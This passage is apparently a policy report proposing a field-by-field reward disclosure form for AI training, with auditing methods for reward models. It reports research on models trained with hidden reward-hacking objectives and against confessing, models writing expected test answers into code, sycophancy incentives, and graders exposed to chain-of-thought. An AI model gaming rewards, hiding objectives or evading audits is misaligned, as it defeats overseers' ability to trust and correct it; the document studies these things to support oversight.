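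| EU public summary | Public | Use of user data, AI feedback and human feedback | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU high-risk documentation | National authorities | What the system is designed to optimise for, and labelling procedures | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California AB 2013 | Public | Types of labels and purpose of datasets | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Public, with some reports to the state | Only where rewards bear on catastrophic risk | January 2026 |
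| New York RAISE Act | Public, with some reports to the state | Only where rewards bear on serious safety risks | January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Regulators, on request | Labelling rules and how the algorithm works | August 2023 |

### Two possible answers to the same field

EU law already requires developers to document part of what a reward disclosure would contain, but the documentation is confidential. Providers covered by Annex XI must be able to give the AI Office a description of the stages of training, the reasons for their main choices, their annotation methods and what the model optimises for, though it is unsettled how exact the description of what it optimises for must be.

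The invented assistant trained on 0.7P + 0.3U shows how much this leaves to the developer. Its developer could write that it trained the model on human preferences and user feedback to make it helpful, honest and safe, or it could give the formula, the spread of each signal, the order of normalisation, β and the final KL divergence. Both would fit within 400 words. The AI Office could calculate from the second version that user feedback supplied 82% of the variation in reward, but would have no reason to suspect this if it saw only the first.

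The Form's sample answer for post-training is closer to the short version, so a provider could reasonably consider the short version sufficient. The AI Office can request additional information to assess compliance and could use this power to obtain the longer version, but it would first have to know that the weights and spreads matter. The Commission could remove much of the doubt about what is sufficient without amending the Act, by making the sample answer for post-training as exact as the one for pretraining.

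## A reward disclosure, field by field

EU law largely lets providers decide how much detail to give about what a model optimises for. A form with a separate field for each important fact would leave less room for vague answers. The specimen below is original, but draws on existing templates, known incidents, experiments and theory. No company, regulator or standards body has reviewed or adopted it.

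### The fields

| Group | What the developer records | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Intended behaviour | The behaviour specification with its version and date, which principle wins in the main conflicts, and the system prompts used in training | Readers need to know the intent to recognise a departure from it |
| (b) Reward signals | Each signal's purpose, type, weight, spread and share of influence, what its scorer can see, and where it applies | A signal with a small weight can dominate, and graders have read reasoning by accident |
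| (c) Reward models | Starting model, loss, treatment of disagreement, accuracy on held-out data, known biases | The same preference data can produce different scores |
| (d) Preference data | Source, size, annotators, instructions, agreement, the model that wrote the answers, share from AI or users, consent | Annotators can only choose between the answers they see |
| (e) Environments and graders | Categories of task, tests and rubrics, known exploits, share of training | Models learn to use flaws in their tasks |
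| (f) Optimisation | Algorithm, normalisation, β with the typical reward gap, KL divergence reached, amount of training, stopping rule | The same rewards can change a model a little or a lot |
| (g) Deliberate exclusions | What the developer chose not to reward, and how it checked | Developers have been wrong about this |
| (h) Reuse of outputs | Which models' answers trained this one, and which later models will train on its answers | Habits can pass from one model to the next |
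| (i) Changes | What changed, when and why, and which events trigger an update | A new signal can weaken an old one |

Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that a Model Report must describe intended behaviour in enough detail for the AI Office to judge whether a company's safety measures suit the model's risks. For example, a rule against helping to build chemical weapons should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them.

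Nobody could record every conflict between principles. Chan counts more than 800 potential conflicts among the more than 30 principles that OpenAI's Model Spec had in December 2025 (30 principles form 435 pairs, or 870 if the order matters). Chan would require only the conflicts that could significantly affect risk. Field (a) could follow a similar rule and cover the conflicts that most often have to be resolved in assigning rewards.

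The hardest entry to write in field (b) may be the signal's purpose. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) reports that even experts commonly arrive at reward functions by trial and error, and that the results can include redundant terms. The paper proposes instead listing the fundamental objectives, choosing measurable outcomes that represent them, and then fitting the weights to people's preferences. A developer who worked by trial and error may not know why a term is there. In that case, "left over from an earlier run" would be a useful entry, because it identifies a reward that someone should justify or remove.

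Some scores influence a model without being part of its reward. Gilbert and colleagues wanted designers to report any metric they use to tune a system, even if the reward doesn't include it. If a team trains ten versions and releases the one that users like best, users' approval has shaped the product even if it had no weight in the reward. Reward models can also affect pretraining. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes using them to filter, weight or annotate pretraining data. The entry on where a signal applies should cover both uses.

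Field (c) has an entry for known biases, which developers acknowledge. OpenAI writes that reward models learn from large, noisy collections of judgements and can pick up sycophancy or superficial preferences about style. Rubrics are easier to inspect because people write them in plain language. But a grader can still apply a readable rubric unreliably, so field (e) should include how often each grader's scores match people's judgements.

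Field (g) covers tests as well as reasoning. A reader of *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* asked for outside confirmation that Anthropic neither trains on something close to its own alignment tests nor quickly adjusts its training in response to their results. Either practice could raise a model's test scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

### The form for an invented assistant

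The entries below are for the invented assistant whose total reward is 0.7P + 0.3U, where P comes from a preference reward model and U from user feedback. Spreads are standard deviations across answers to the same prompt.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| (a) Intended behaviour | Behaviour specification, version 3, 1 June. Accuracy comes before support for the user. Training used only the standard chat system prompt. |
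| (b) Signal P | Purpose: accurate and helpful answers. A reward model fitted to comparisons. It sees the prompt and final answer, and applies to all prompts. Weight 0.7, spread 0.2. Share of influence: 18% at the start of training, 38% at the end. |
| (b) Signal U | Purpose: answers that users like. A reward model fitted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It sees the conversation and final answer, and applies to all prompts. Weight 0.3, spread 1.0 at the start and 0.6 at the end. Share of influence: 82%, then 62%. |
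| (b) Combination | Added without normalisation. Correlation close to zero. Staff chose the final version by its thumbs-up rate in an A/B test. |
| (c) Reward models | Both start from the company's 8-billion-parameter base model. P uses the Bradley-Terry loss, keeps every annotator's vote and predicts 71% of held-out choices. U predicts 68% of held-out votes. Known bias: when an answer endorses a user's false claim, P falls by 0.3 and U rises by 1.0. |
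| (d) Preference data | For P: 100,000 comparisons by 220 vendor staff in four countries, three to each comparison. All three agreed on 58%. A language model labelled another 25,000. The previous assistant wrote the answers. Instructions attached, version 5. For U: 2 million votes from users who had left data sharing on. |
| (e) Environments and graders | None. Prompts: 60% general questions, 25% writing, 15% personal advice. Known exploit: ending an answer with praise for the user raises U by 0.4. Not fixed. |
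| (f) Optimisation | Policy gradient without normalisation. β = 0.2, covering reasoning and answer. Typical reward gap between two answers at the start: 0.37. KL divergence reached: 1.1. 2,000 steps, 10% of post-training computation. Training stopped after 200 steps without better ratings from new annotators. |
| (g) Deliberate exclusions | Chain of thought and answer length. Staff read 200 random inputs to the scorers and found no reasoning. Nobody checked whether longer answers score higher. |
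| (h) Reuse of outputs | 90,000 answers from the previous assistant went into supervised fine-tuning. 180,000 answers from this one will go into the next. |
| (i) Changes | Signal U is new. P previously supplied the whole reward. Triggers: a new signal, a newly found exploit, or a change of 10 percentage points in any share. Next review in three months. |

From these entries, a reader can find a problem that neither reward model's accuracy would reveal. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the assistant can endorse it or correct it. Endorsing it changes the total reward by:

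0.3 × 1.0 − 0.7 × 0.3 = +0.09

Training therefore favours endorsing the claim, although the specification puts accuracy first. At β = 0.2, fully optimised training would multiply the odds of endorsement by e^(0.09/0.2), or about 1.6. The developer can reverse the incentive by reducing the weight of U below 0.23, provided the two weights still add to 1.

As in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, the A/B test would not have caught this, because it relied on the same kind of votes as the reward.

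The number of inputs in field (g) matters too, because a developer that reports finding nothing may have searched thoroughly or read only five examples. Reading 200 random inputs gives about a 95% chance of catching an exposure that affects 1.5% of inputs, the rate OpenAI found in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but only about a 2% chance of catching one that affects 0.01%.

### Useful and evasive answers

| Field | Evasive answer | Useful answer |
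|---|---|---|
| (b) Reward signals | "We combine several signals, including user feedback, to make the assistant more helpful." | "Votes have a weight of 0.3 but supply 82% of the variation in reward at the start of training." |
| (g) Deliberate exclusions | "We applied no direct pressure to the chain of thought." | "We found no reasoning in 200 random scorer inputs. The KL penalty does cover the reasoning." |

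Both evasive answers could be true. One test of an answer is whether it would have to change if the training changed. The developer could double the weight of the votes without having to change the first evasive answer.

The second evasive answer resembles OpenAI's assurance to the evaluator METR that there had been no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. A reader can't tell which kinds of pressure the word "direct" leaves out. The assurance might not cover a grader that reads the reasoning while scoring something else, which OpenAI later found had happened with other models.

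### What fits into existing documents

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) divides a machine learning task into data, a model and an optimisation problem, each with its own document. The specimen uses much the same division.

| Document | Fields it could hold | What its template would need |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's Model Card | (a), and the algorithm, β and KL divergence from (f) | Separate lines for the specification's version, β and KL divergence |
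| A Model Card for each reward model | (c) | Lines for the starting model and treatment of disagreement |
| A Datasheet for each preference dataset | (d) | Questions about annotators' instructions and the model that wrote the answers |
| A new document | (b), (e), (g), (h), (i) and the rest of (f) | Links to the other three |

A reward model is a trained model, so it can have its own Model Card even if the developer never releases it. The reward disclosure is still necessary because some facts depend on how the components are combined. For example, the user feedback model supplies 82% of the variation only when it is used with this preference model and these weights. If the company reused the user feedback model in another product, its influence could be very different even if its Model Card stayed the same.

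### Trade secrets

Many companies regard details of their training as valuable property. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, the state's law on training data summaries. *xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026) quotes the company's argument that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

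In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

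The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech argument. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

A law on reward disclosure would face a stronger trade secret claim than AB 2013 does. AB 2013 requires general summaries, whereas a rubric or a set of weights is specific enough that a company could show that it keeps the details secret and that competitors would want them. The free speech analysis also depended partly on AB 2013 making companies address the public directly instead of reporting to the government, so a duty to file the full form with a regulator might be easier to defend than a duty to publish it.

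Some of the most useful entries reveal little that a competitor could copy. For the invented assistant, a user feedback share of 82% is consistent with its weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and spreads of 1.0 and 0.2, but also with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and spreads of 3.0 and about 0.16. Competitors would learn how much users' approval matters, but they could not work out the formula or rebuild either reward model.

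*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares California's summaries to an ingredient label. The comparison fits shares of influence even better, because food labels list ingredients in order of quantity without giving the recipe.

### People and models that exploit a known reward

If users knew that their votes accounted for most of the variation in reward, an organised group would have more reason to vote in bulk for the answers it wanted. If the company used a published reward model to filter pretraining data, website owners might also write pages to score well on it, much as they already write for search engines.

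How much a disclosure would help attackers depends on its detail. Anyone can see the thumbs buttons in a product, so an attacker gains little from learning that a company trains on votes. The company's methods for detecting suspicious votes would help an attacker more, so they belong in a confidential version. Keeping a reward model's weaknesses secret also doesn't stop the language model in training from finding them. A company could publish some of the scorers it uses in training and keep its test scorers secret, so that outsiders could study the rewards without learning how to pass the tests.

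Models may also read the disclosure. In the o3 experiment on reward-seeking, OpenAI and Apollo Research changed a model's behaviour by training it on invented documents about its grader. They chose this method because models can treat claims about the grader as suspect when they appear in a prompt. A published disclosure could have a similar effect if it entered a later model's pretraining data.

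The researchers wrote whole collections of documents for the purpose. A single form would probably have much less effect, although news coverage and commentary could repeat its contents many times. Developers could filter disclosures out of pretraining data and publish a rubric's exact wording only after retiring it, but a capable model could still guess what its graders reward.

### Cost, routine and obsolescence

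Developers already neglect many of the documents that researchers have designed for them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that new checklists duplicate work. They analysed public test results for 5,816 models and found that, for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. When both a developer and an outside party had reported a result, the developers' reports included none of these settings, compared with 16.6% in the outside reports.

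Their solution is to collect entries automatically from existing sources and accept partly completed cards. Much of a reward disclosure could work the same way. Weights, β and the number of steps are usually in configuration files, and a short script can calculate spreads and shares from logged scores. A small developer that fine-tunes an open model on a public preference dataset could link to the dataset's documentation for field (d) and write "none" in field (e). Tests for bias and inspections of scorer inputs need more staff time, so the developer might have to write "not tested", which would still be more informative than leaving those fields blank.

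It is harder to decide how much documentation is enough. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) identifies 217 items from earlier templates and the documentation of 240 widely used projects, and prioritises them partly by how often projects report them. This keeps expectations realistic, but it would probably give β and shares of influence a low priority, because few developers publish them. For reward disclosure, evidence that a detail changes behaviour is a better guide than how often developers report it.

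A developer could also complete every field without thinking about any of them. One defence is to compare the form with the company's other statements. Chan suggests this for behaviour specifications, reasoning that a company that tests its model for sycophancy presumably intends the model not to be sycophantic. If the same company's reward disclosure contained nothing relevant to sycophancy, a regulator could ask why. Requiring numbers also makes it harder to reuse stock phrases. But a team could still copy last year's list of known biases, and readers might not notice until somebody tested the reward model again.

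Any update to a model can make entries out of date. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) presents Reward Reports, which include a changelog, as one way to keep documentation current after release. The triggers in field (i) matter more than the regular review, because a reward can change the day after a review. Companies that have signed the EU's Code already need current records, because the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits them to give the AI Office the most up-to-date version of the information it requests.

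The fields can also become obsolete, as the 2023 list for human feedback did when unit tests and graders became common sources of reward. The specimen therefore defines a reward signal by its effect in training, so that a new kind of scorer would fit into field (b) without a new template.

### Public, customer and confidential versions

Developers, researchers and civil society groups disagree about how much to publish, but their positions leave room for publishing some information and restricting access to the rest. The day after it sued, xAI published a high-level data summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. Lambert and colleagues write that users should be told which preferences a model is meant to have, and they favour releasing reward models at least in part. Casper and colleagues want companies to be open with the public, auditors or both about key details of high-stakes models.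 They argue that a company can often describe its safety measures without revealing how to build them.

appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* notes with concern that companies that build on a model do not receive several parts of the EU's Model Documentation Form, including information about data management practices. These companies may need to know about rewards that conflict with their product's purpose, such as a reward for users' approval in a model used for tutoring.

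The European Commission's Form gives different readers the same fact at different levels of precision. The AI Office can obtain the number of parameters to two significant figures, while customers receive a range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion. A company could disclose shares of influence and the amount of reinforcement learning in the same way.

| Group | Public | Customers also receive | Regulators and auditors also receive |
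|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Intended behaviour | The full specification and its version | Notice of changes that affect their product | Any unpublished guidance used in training |
| (b) Reward signals | Purpose, type, what each scorer sees, and share of influence in broad bands | Shares for the kinds of task they use | Exact weights, spreads and scoring code |
| (c) Reward models | Main known biases | Test results for their field | The reward models and full test results |
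| (d) Preference data | Types of source, a summary of instructions, pay and consent | Languages and subjects covered | Full instructions, vendors and individual votes |
| (e) Environments and graders | Categories of task and exploits already fixed | Unfixed exploits that affect their product | All tests, rubrics and known exploits |
| (f) Optimisation | Algorithm, what the KL penalty covers, and amount of training as a range | Nothing further | β, reward gaps, KL divergence and exact amount of training |
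| (g) Deliberate exclusions | The full entry | Nothing further | The inputs that staff inspected |
| (h) Reuse of outputs | Which models contributed answers | Whether their own users' conversations contributed | The reused data and how staff selected them |
| (i) Changes | Dates and plain descriptions | Advance notice where possible | The complete log |

It is difficult to decide when a disclosure should include known exploits. Anthropic published its faulty login tasks, which gave other developers a chance to look for the same flaw. An exploit that still works in a released product is more like an unpatched security hole, and the developer has good reason to fix it before publishing. The developer may need to warn customers privately in the meantime.

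Field (g) should be fully public. Outside researchers who study a model's reasoning need to know whether a grader could have influenced it, and the entry reveals almost nothing about how to build a competing model.

Regulators already ask for this kind of information after something has gone wrong. Casper and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission put similar questions to OpenAI in 2023 in response to problems with ChatGPT. If a completed confidential version were already on file, a regulator could compare the company's explanation with what the company had recorded before the problem appeared.

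Companies would have an incentive to move as much as possible into the confidential column. To limit this, the public version should name every field the company has withheld or shortened and give a specific reason for each. A regulator can examine a reason such as "The rubric took two years to develop and competitors could copy it", whereas "commercially sensitive" is as general as the claims that failed to persuade the judge in xAI's case.

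## What auditors could check

An auditor with a completed reward disclosure has to check whether its entries are true, and can also use them to look for faults that the developer missed. Experiments on auditing mostly concern the search for faults, and measure how often investigators with different kinds of access to a model find a known flaw.

### Searching for a hidden flaw

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the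 team that could only send prompts and read replies did not.

The result is encouraging for disclosure, but it doesn't show how much the training data helped, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the weights. One unsuccessful team is also too small a sample to estimate a success rate. A cleaner experiment would give some teams only the weights, others the weights and the data, and others a record of the rewards.

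Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examine 56 models. In the main experiments, each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, or writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The researchers had also trained the models not to confess. The investigator ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

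| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and results from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper model that gets the target to continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the target's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

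Access to the target's internals did not reliably improve the audit. Some models had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, five tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind, the same tools lowered the rate by more than three percentage points. How a model had acquired its behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the training method that was easiest to audit to 22.2% for the hardest.

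None of these tools gave the investigator a record of the target's training, though one failure suggests that it would have helped. The target had learned to write test answers into its code, and a tool that examined its internals found features related to competitive programming. The investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri's team concluded that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. A disclosure that listed passing visible tests as the only coding reward would have given the investigator the right hypothesis.

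Auditors can probably do better now, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025. But the hidden behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier to find than behaviours that emerge from a large mixture of rewards.

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access in more detail. They trained small neural networks as auditors, varying each one's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. One task was to detect lies by large language models. The score was the probability that an auditor would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer. Having both raised it to 0.98. But even with full access, the average was only 0.67 on kinds of lie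 that had not appeared in the auditors' training, so an auditing tool that works on known faults may fail on new ones.

In another task, a simulated developer sometimes answered an auditor's query with a small classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answer could not detect this, however many queries they made. A company could deceive an auditor in a similar way by answering queries with a reward model other than the one it had used in training.

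The level of access made little difference when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. That quantity is an average of the classifier's outputs, so making more queries improved the estimate most. The right level of access depends on the claim being tested, so an auditor should choose the test before negotiating access.

### Testing a reward model against its label

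For a reward model, the claim to check is often a label such as "helpfulness". ArmoRM, a reward model from Wang and colleagues, is a good test case because it scores each of its 19 objectives separately. An auditor can measure how often each score is higher for the answer people preferred.

The results depend heavily on which answers are scored. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, only one of the 19 scores, readability, matches people's choices at least 65% of the time. The helpfulness score matches them 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. On the RewardBench test set, 17 of the 19 scores reach 65%.

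This is partly because the preferred answer in an HH-RLHF pair usually differs from the other in several ways. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, people rated individual answers on separate qualities, so an auditor can select pairs that differ mainly in one of them. ArmoRM's verbosity score is right for 95% of the pairs selected for verbosity, compared with 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs. However, a score that tracks the quality it is named after can also track others. On pairs selected for helpfulness, the safety score picks the more helpful answer 71% of the time and the helpfulness score 67%.

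A developer could make the same label look accurate or inaccurate by choosing the test data. To prevent this, an auditor should write new test pairs that differ in the labelled quality and as little else as possible.

An auditor has to test ArmoRM's final reward as well as its separate scores, because the weights on those scores change with the prompt. An accurate safety score may have almost no weight on the prompts where safety matters. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) can analyse each objective separately, and its documentation warns that treating the combined reward as a single fixed direction inside the model would be misleading.

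General benchmarks are a poor substitute for these tests. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), researchers used nine strong reward models to train language models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the trained language models all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best-scoring language model was trained with the reward model that had the second-lowest benchmark score.

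If a company reports that its reward model leads a public ranking, an auditor still knows little about what the model will teach an assistant. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how three benchmarks rank reward models with how well those models work in PPO training. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A good benchmark score also doesn't rule out social bias, as the title of *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) indicates.

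### Putting a reward model into words

An auditor needs some idea of what might be wrong before writing test pairs. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a method OpenAI researchers developed to generate such ideas automatically. ARGO searches for a written rubric that leads a language-model judge to make the same choices as the reward model.

A language model first writes candidate rubrics. The judge applies each rubric to many pairs of answers, and ARGO uses KL divergence to measure how much the judge's probabilities differ from the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics that produce a close match, and ARGO adds notes on earlier attempts to the next prompt. If the reward model gives the scattering answer an 82% chance of being preferred to the vague one, a rubric that leads the judge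 to give it 80% has a divergence of about 0.001 on this pair, while a rubric that leads the judge to give it 60% has a divergence of about 0.11.

OpenAI tried ARGO on reward models for two groups of people, one resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and the other made up of experts who knew the company's policies. According to the rubric for ordinary users, the reward model gave high scores to concrete results such as code and lists, even if they contained minor inaccuracies. It also favored answers that confidently confirmed the user's premise. The rubric for the experts put more emphasis on accuracy and exact instructions. The groups had judged different prompts and answers, so their preferences may not explain the whole difference.

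ARGO also produced a rubric for a reward model that judged web pages. The rubric gave more weight to content and appearance than to whether a page worked, and in one example the reward model had preferred an attractive page with broken buttons. A developer could have described this reward model as rewarding good design.

The rubrics are incomplete. For ordinary users, they reached about 76% agreement with the reward model, where guessing would give 50%. About a quarter of the reward model's choices remain unexplained, and some of these could reflect a serious flaw. Rubrics that ARGO fitted directly to users' votes reached only about 64%, probably because the votes are noisier than the reward model's scores. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training on the edited version would remove the behaviour.

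An auditor could test each line of a rubric on new pairs. For example, in the specimen form for the invented assistant, the user feedback score U rises by 1.0 when an answer endorses a false claim. If the standard deviation of this change across pairs is 0.5, 200 pairs are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.07, with 95% confidence. Both ARGO and this test need the reward model's scores but not its weights, so a company could allow them without handing over the model.

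### Reading what the graders received

To find out whether graders could read the chain of thought, an auditor needs a log of exactly what each grader received. Suppose a fault affects a share f of all scored episodes, and the auditor reads n random ones. Each has a probability of 1 − f of being clean, so the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding the fault, this must be no more than 0.05:

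(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

| Share of episodes affected | Episodes to read |
|---|---|
| 8%, as in Claude Mythos Preview | 36 |
| 1.5%, as in GPT-5.4 Thinking | 199 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare fault at least once, an auditor needs to read about 3/f randomly chosen episodes, where f is the fraction of episodes with the fault. An auditor can read 36 episodes in an afternoon, which is enough for a fault that occurs in 8% of episodes. A fault that occurs in one episode in a thousand requires about 3,000 episodes, which takes weeks to read.

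The calculation assumes that the auditor samples at random from all scored episodes and reads only a small fraction of them. The smaller error in Claude Opus 4.6 was concentrated towards the end of training, so a sample of early episodes would probably have missed it. The calculation also assumes that the log is complete and accurate, and that the auditor recognises the fault every time. To find a fault that affects 8% of episodes, an auditor who recognises it only half the time needs to read 74 episodes instead of 36.

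An auditor who reads only a sample of episodes can miss a fault. If 200 randomly chosen episodes from a run of 10 million show no fault, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the fault affects fewer than about 150,000 episodes.

The figure of 36 also applies to the run as a whole. To have the same chance of finding a fault that affects 8% of the episodes in a particular environment, the auditor would have to read 36 episodes from that environment, or 18,000 to cover all 500 environments. Software can search all the logs for exposed reasoning, as OpenAI's did, and the auditor can then read a random sample to look for cases the software missed.

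An auditor could check whether exposed reasoning changed the reward by using the logged inputs to repeat OpenAI's comparison of graders with and without access to the reasoning. Graders can give the same input slightly different scores each time, so the auditor would also have to rescore some unchanged inputs to measure that variation.

### Checking weights and preference data

A claim that the reward weights are fixed is among the easiest to check. Suppose the invented assistant's log gives one answer P = 0.6, U = 1.0 and a total reward of 0.72. It gives another answer P = 0.8, U = 0.5 and a total of 0.71. If the total is a weighted sum of the two scores, only weights of 0.7 for P and 0.3 for U fit both answers. An answer with P = 0.5 and U = 0.4 should have a total of 0.47. If the logged total is 0.27, the code must have applied a penalty or condition that the form doesn't mention.

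If the same log includes several answers to each prompt, the auditor can also use it to calculate each signal's share of influence. To check that the log is genuine, the auditor can rerun the scoring code on a sample of stored answers. This works only if the developer has kept the versions of the code and reward models it used at the time.

Auditors can check preference data against records held outside the training system, such as vendor invoices. The specimen form lists 100,000 comparisons with three votes each, so the vendor's invoices should cover about 300,000 votes. An invoice for only 100,000 votes would suggest that a language model supplied the rest, or that most comparisons had only one annotator. Auditors can also recalculate the agreement rate from the individual votes.

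Other tests start from the trained model. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) covers ways to test whether particular documents were in a model's training data. The auditor needs the probability the model gives to each token and, for fine-tuning data, access to the model as it was before fine-tuning. These tests suit direct preference optimization better than reward models. If a developer uses comparisons only to fit a reward model, the language model never trains directly on the text of those comparisons, so its probabilities are little help in detecting them.

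Auditors could check more directly by fitting a new reward model to the disclosed data, using the disclosed starting model and formula. Training is partly random, so they would have to fit several and see whether the company's reward model scores answers very differently from all of them. A large difference could reveal missing data or undisclosed relabelling, such as the 1,000 reversed labels in the experiment by Movva and colleagues.

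The table matches the main claims in a disclosure with possible tests.

| Claim | Test | Access needed | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model scores accuracy | Score new pairs that differ mainly in accuracy | Queries to the reward model | The score depends on something else |
| The list of known biases is complete | Use ARGO to suggest biases, then test each one | Many queries to the reward model | A bias the developer missed or left out |
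| No grader saw the reasoning | Search all logs and read a random sample | Complete grader inputs | Exposure, though not necessarily harm |
| User feedback has a weight of 0.3 | Recalculate the total rewards | Separate scores, totals and code | A different weight, or a hidden term |
| User feedback supplies 82% of the variation | Calculate the spread within each prompt | Scores for several answers per prompt | Another signal has more influence than stated |
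| Three people judged each comparison | Compare votes with invoices | Individual votes and vendor records | Missing votes or AI labels |
| The reward model learned from this data | Fit several new reward models | Data, starting model, formula and computing power | Undisclosed data or relabelling |
| Training reached a KL divergence of 1.1 | Compare the probabilities of sampled answers | Trained and reference models | More or less optimisation than stated |

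### Access inside AI companies

Most of these tests need material that companies don't give to the public. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies as embedded assessors, which could make such tests possible.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, partly because information about training is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks evaluators need information about how models were trained as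 well as access to the models.

METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reward training is not on that list, so METR may be able to examine weights and graders. But without customer data, it might not be able to check rewards based on users' votes or conversations.

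Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research has the assignment closest to a reward audit and is sending six people for four months. One question in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes terms that give Apollo selected checkpoints (saved versions of a model), relevant training data and records of changes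 to training. Apollo plans a separate public report on training incentives.

The other three assignments deal less directly with the rewards themselves. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring data. Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviours such as reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The company Goodfire will analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of the four is assigned to check a complete record of rewards against code and logs.

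METR wanted broader access than this, proposing in October that outside experimenters should ideally have access comparable to an employee's, including the training code, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Without the scoring code, METR could find misbehaviour in the run but might not be able to trace it to a reward.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a grader once read the reasoning, Apollo couldn't publish that on the engineer's word alone, but it could establish the fact itself if it had the logs.

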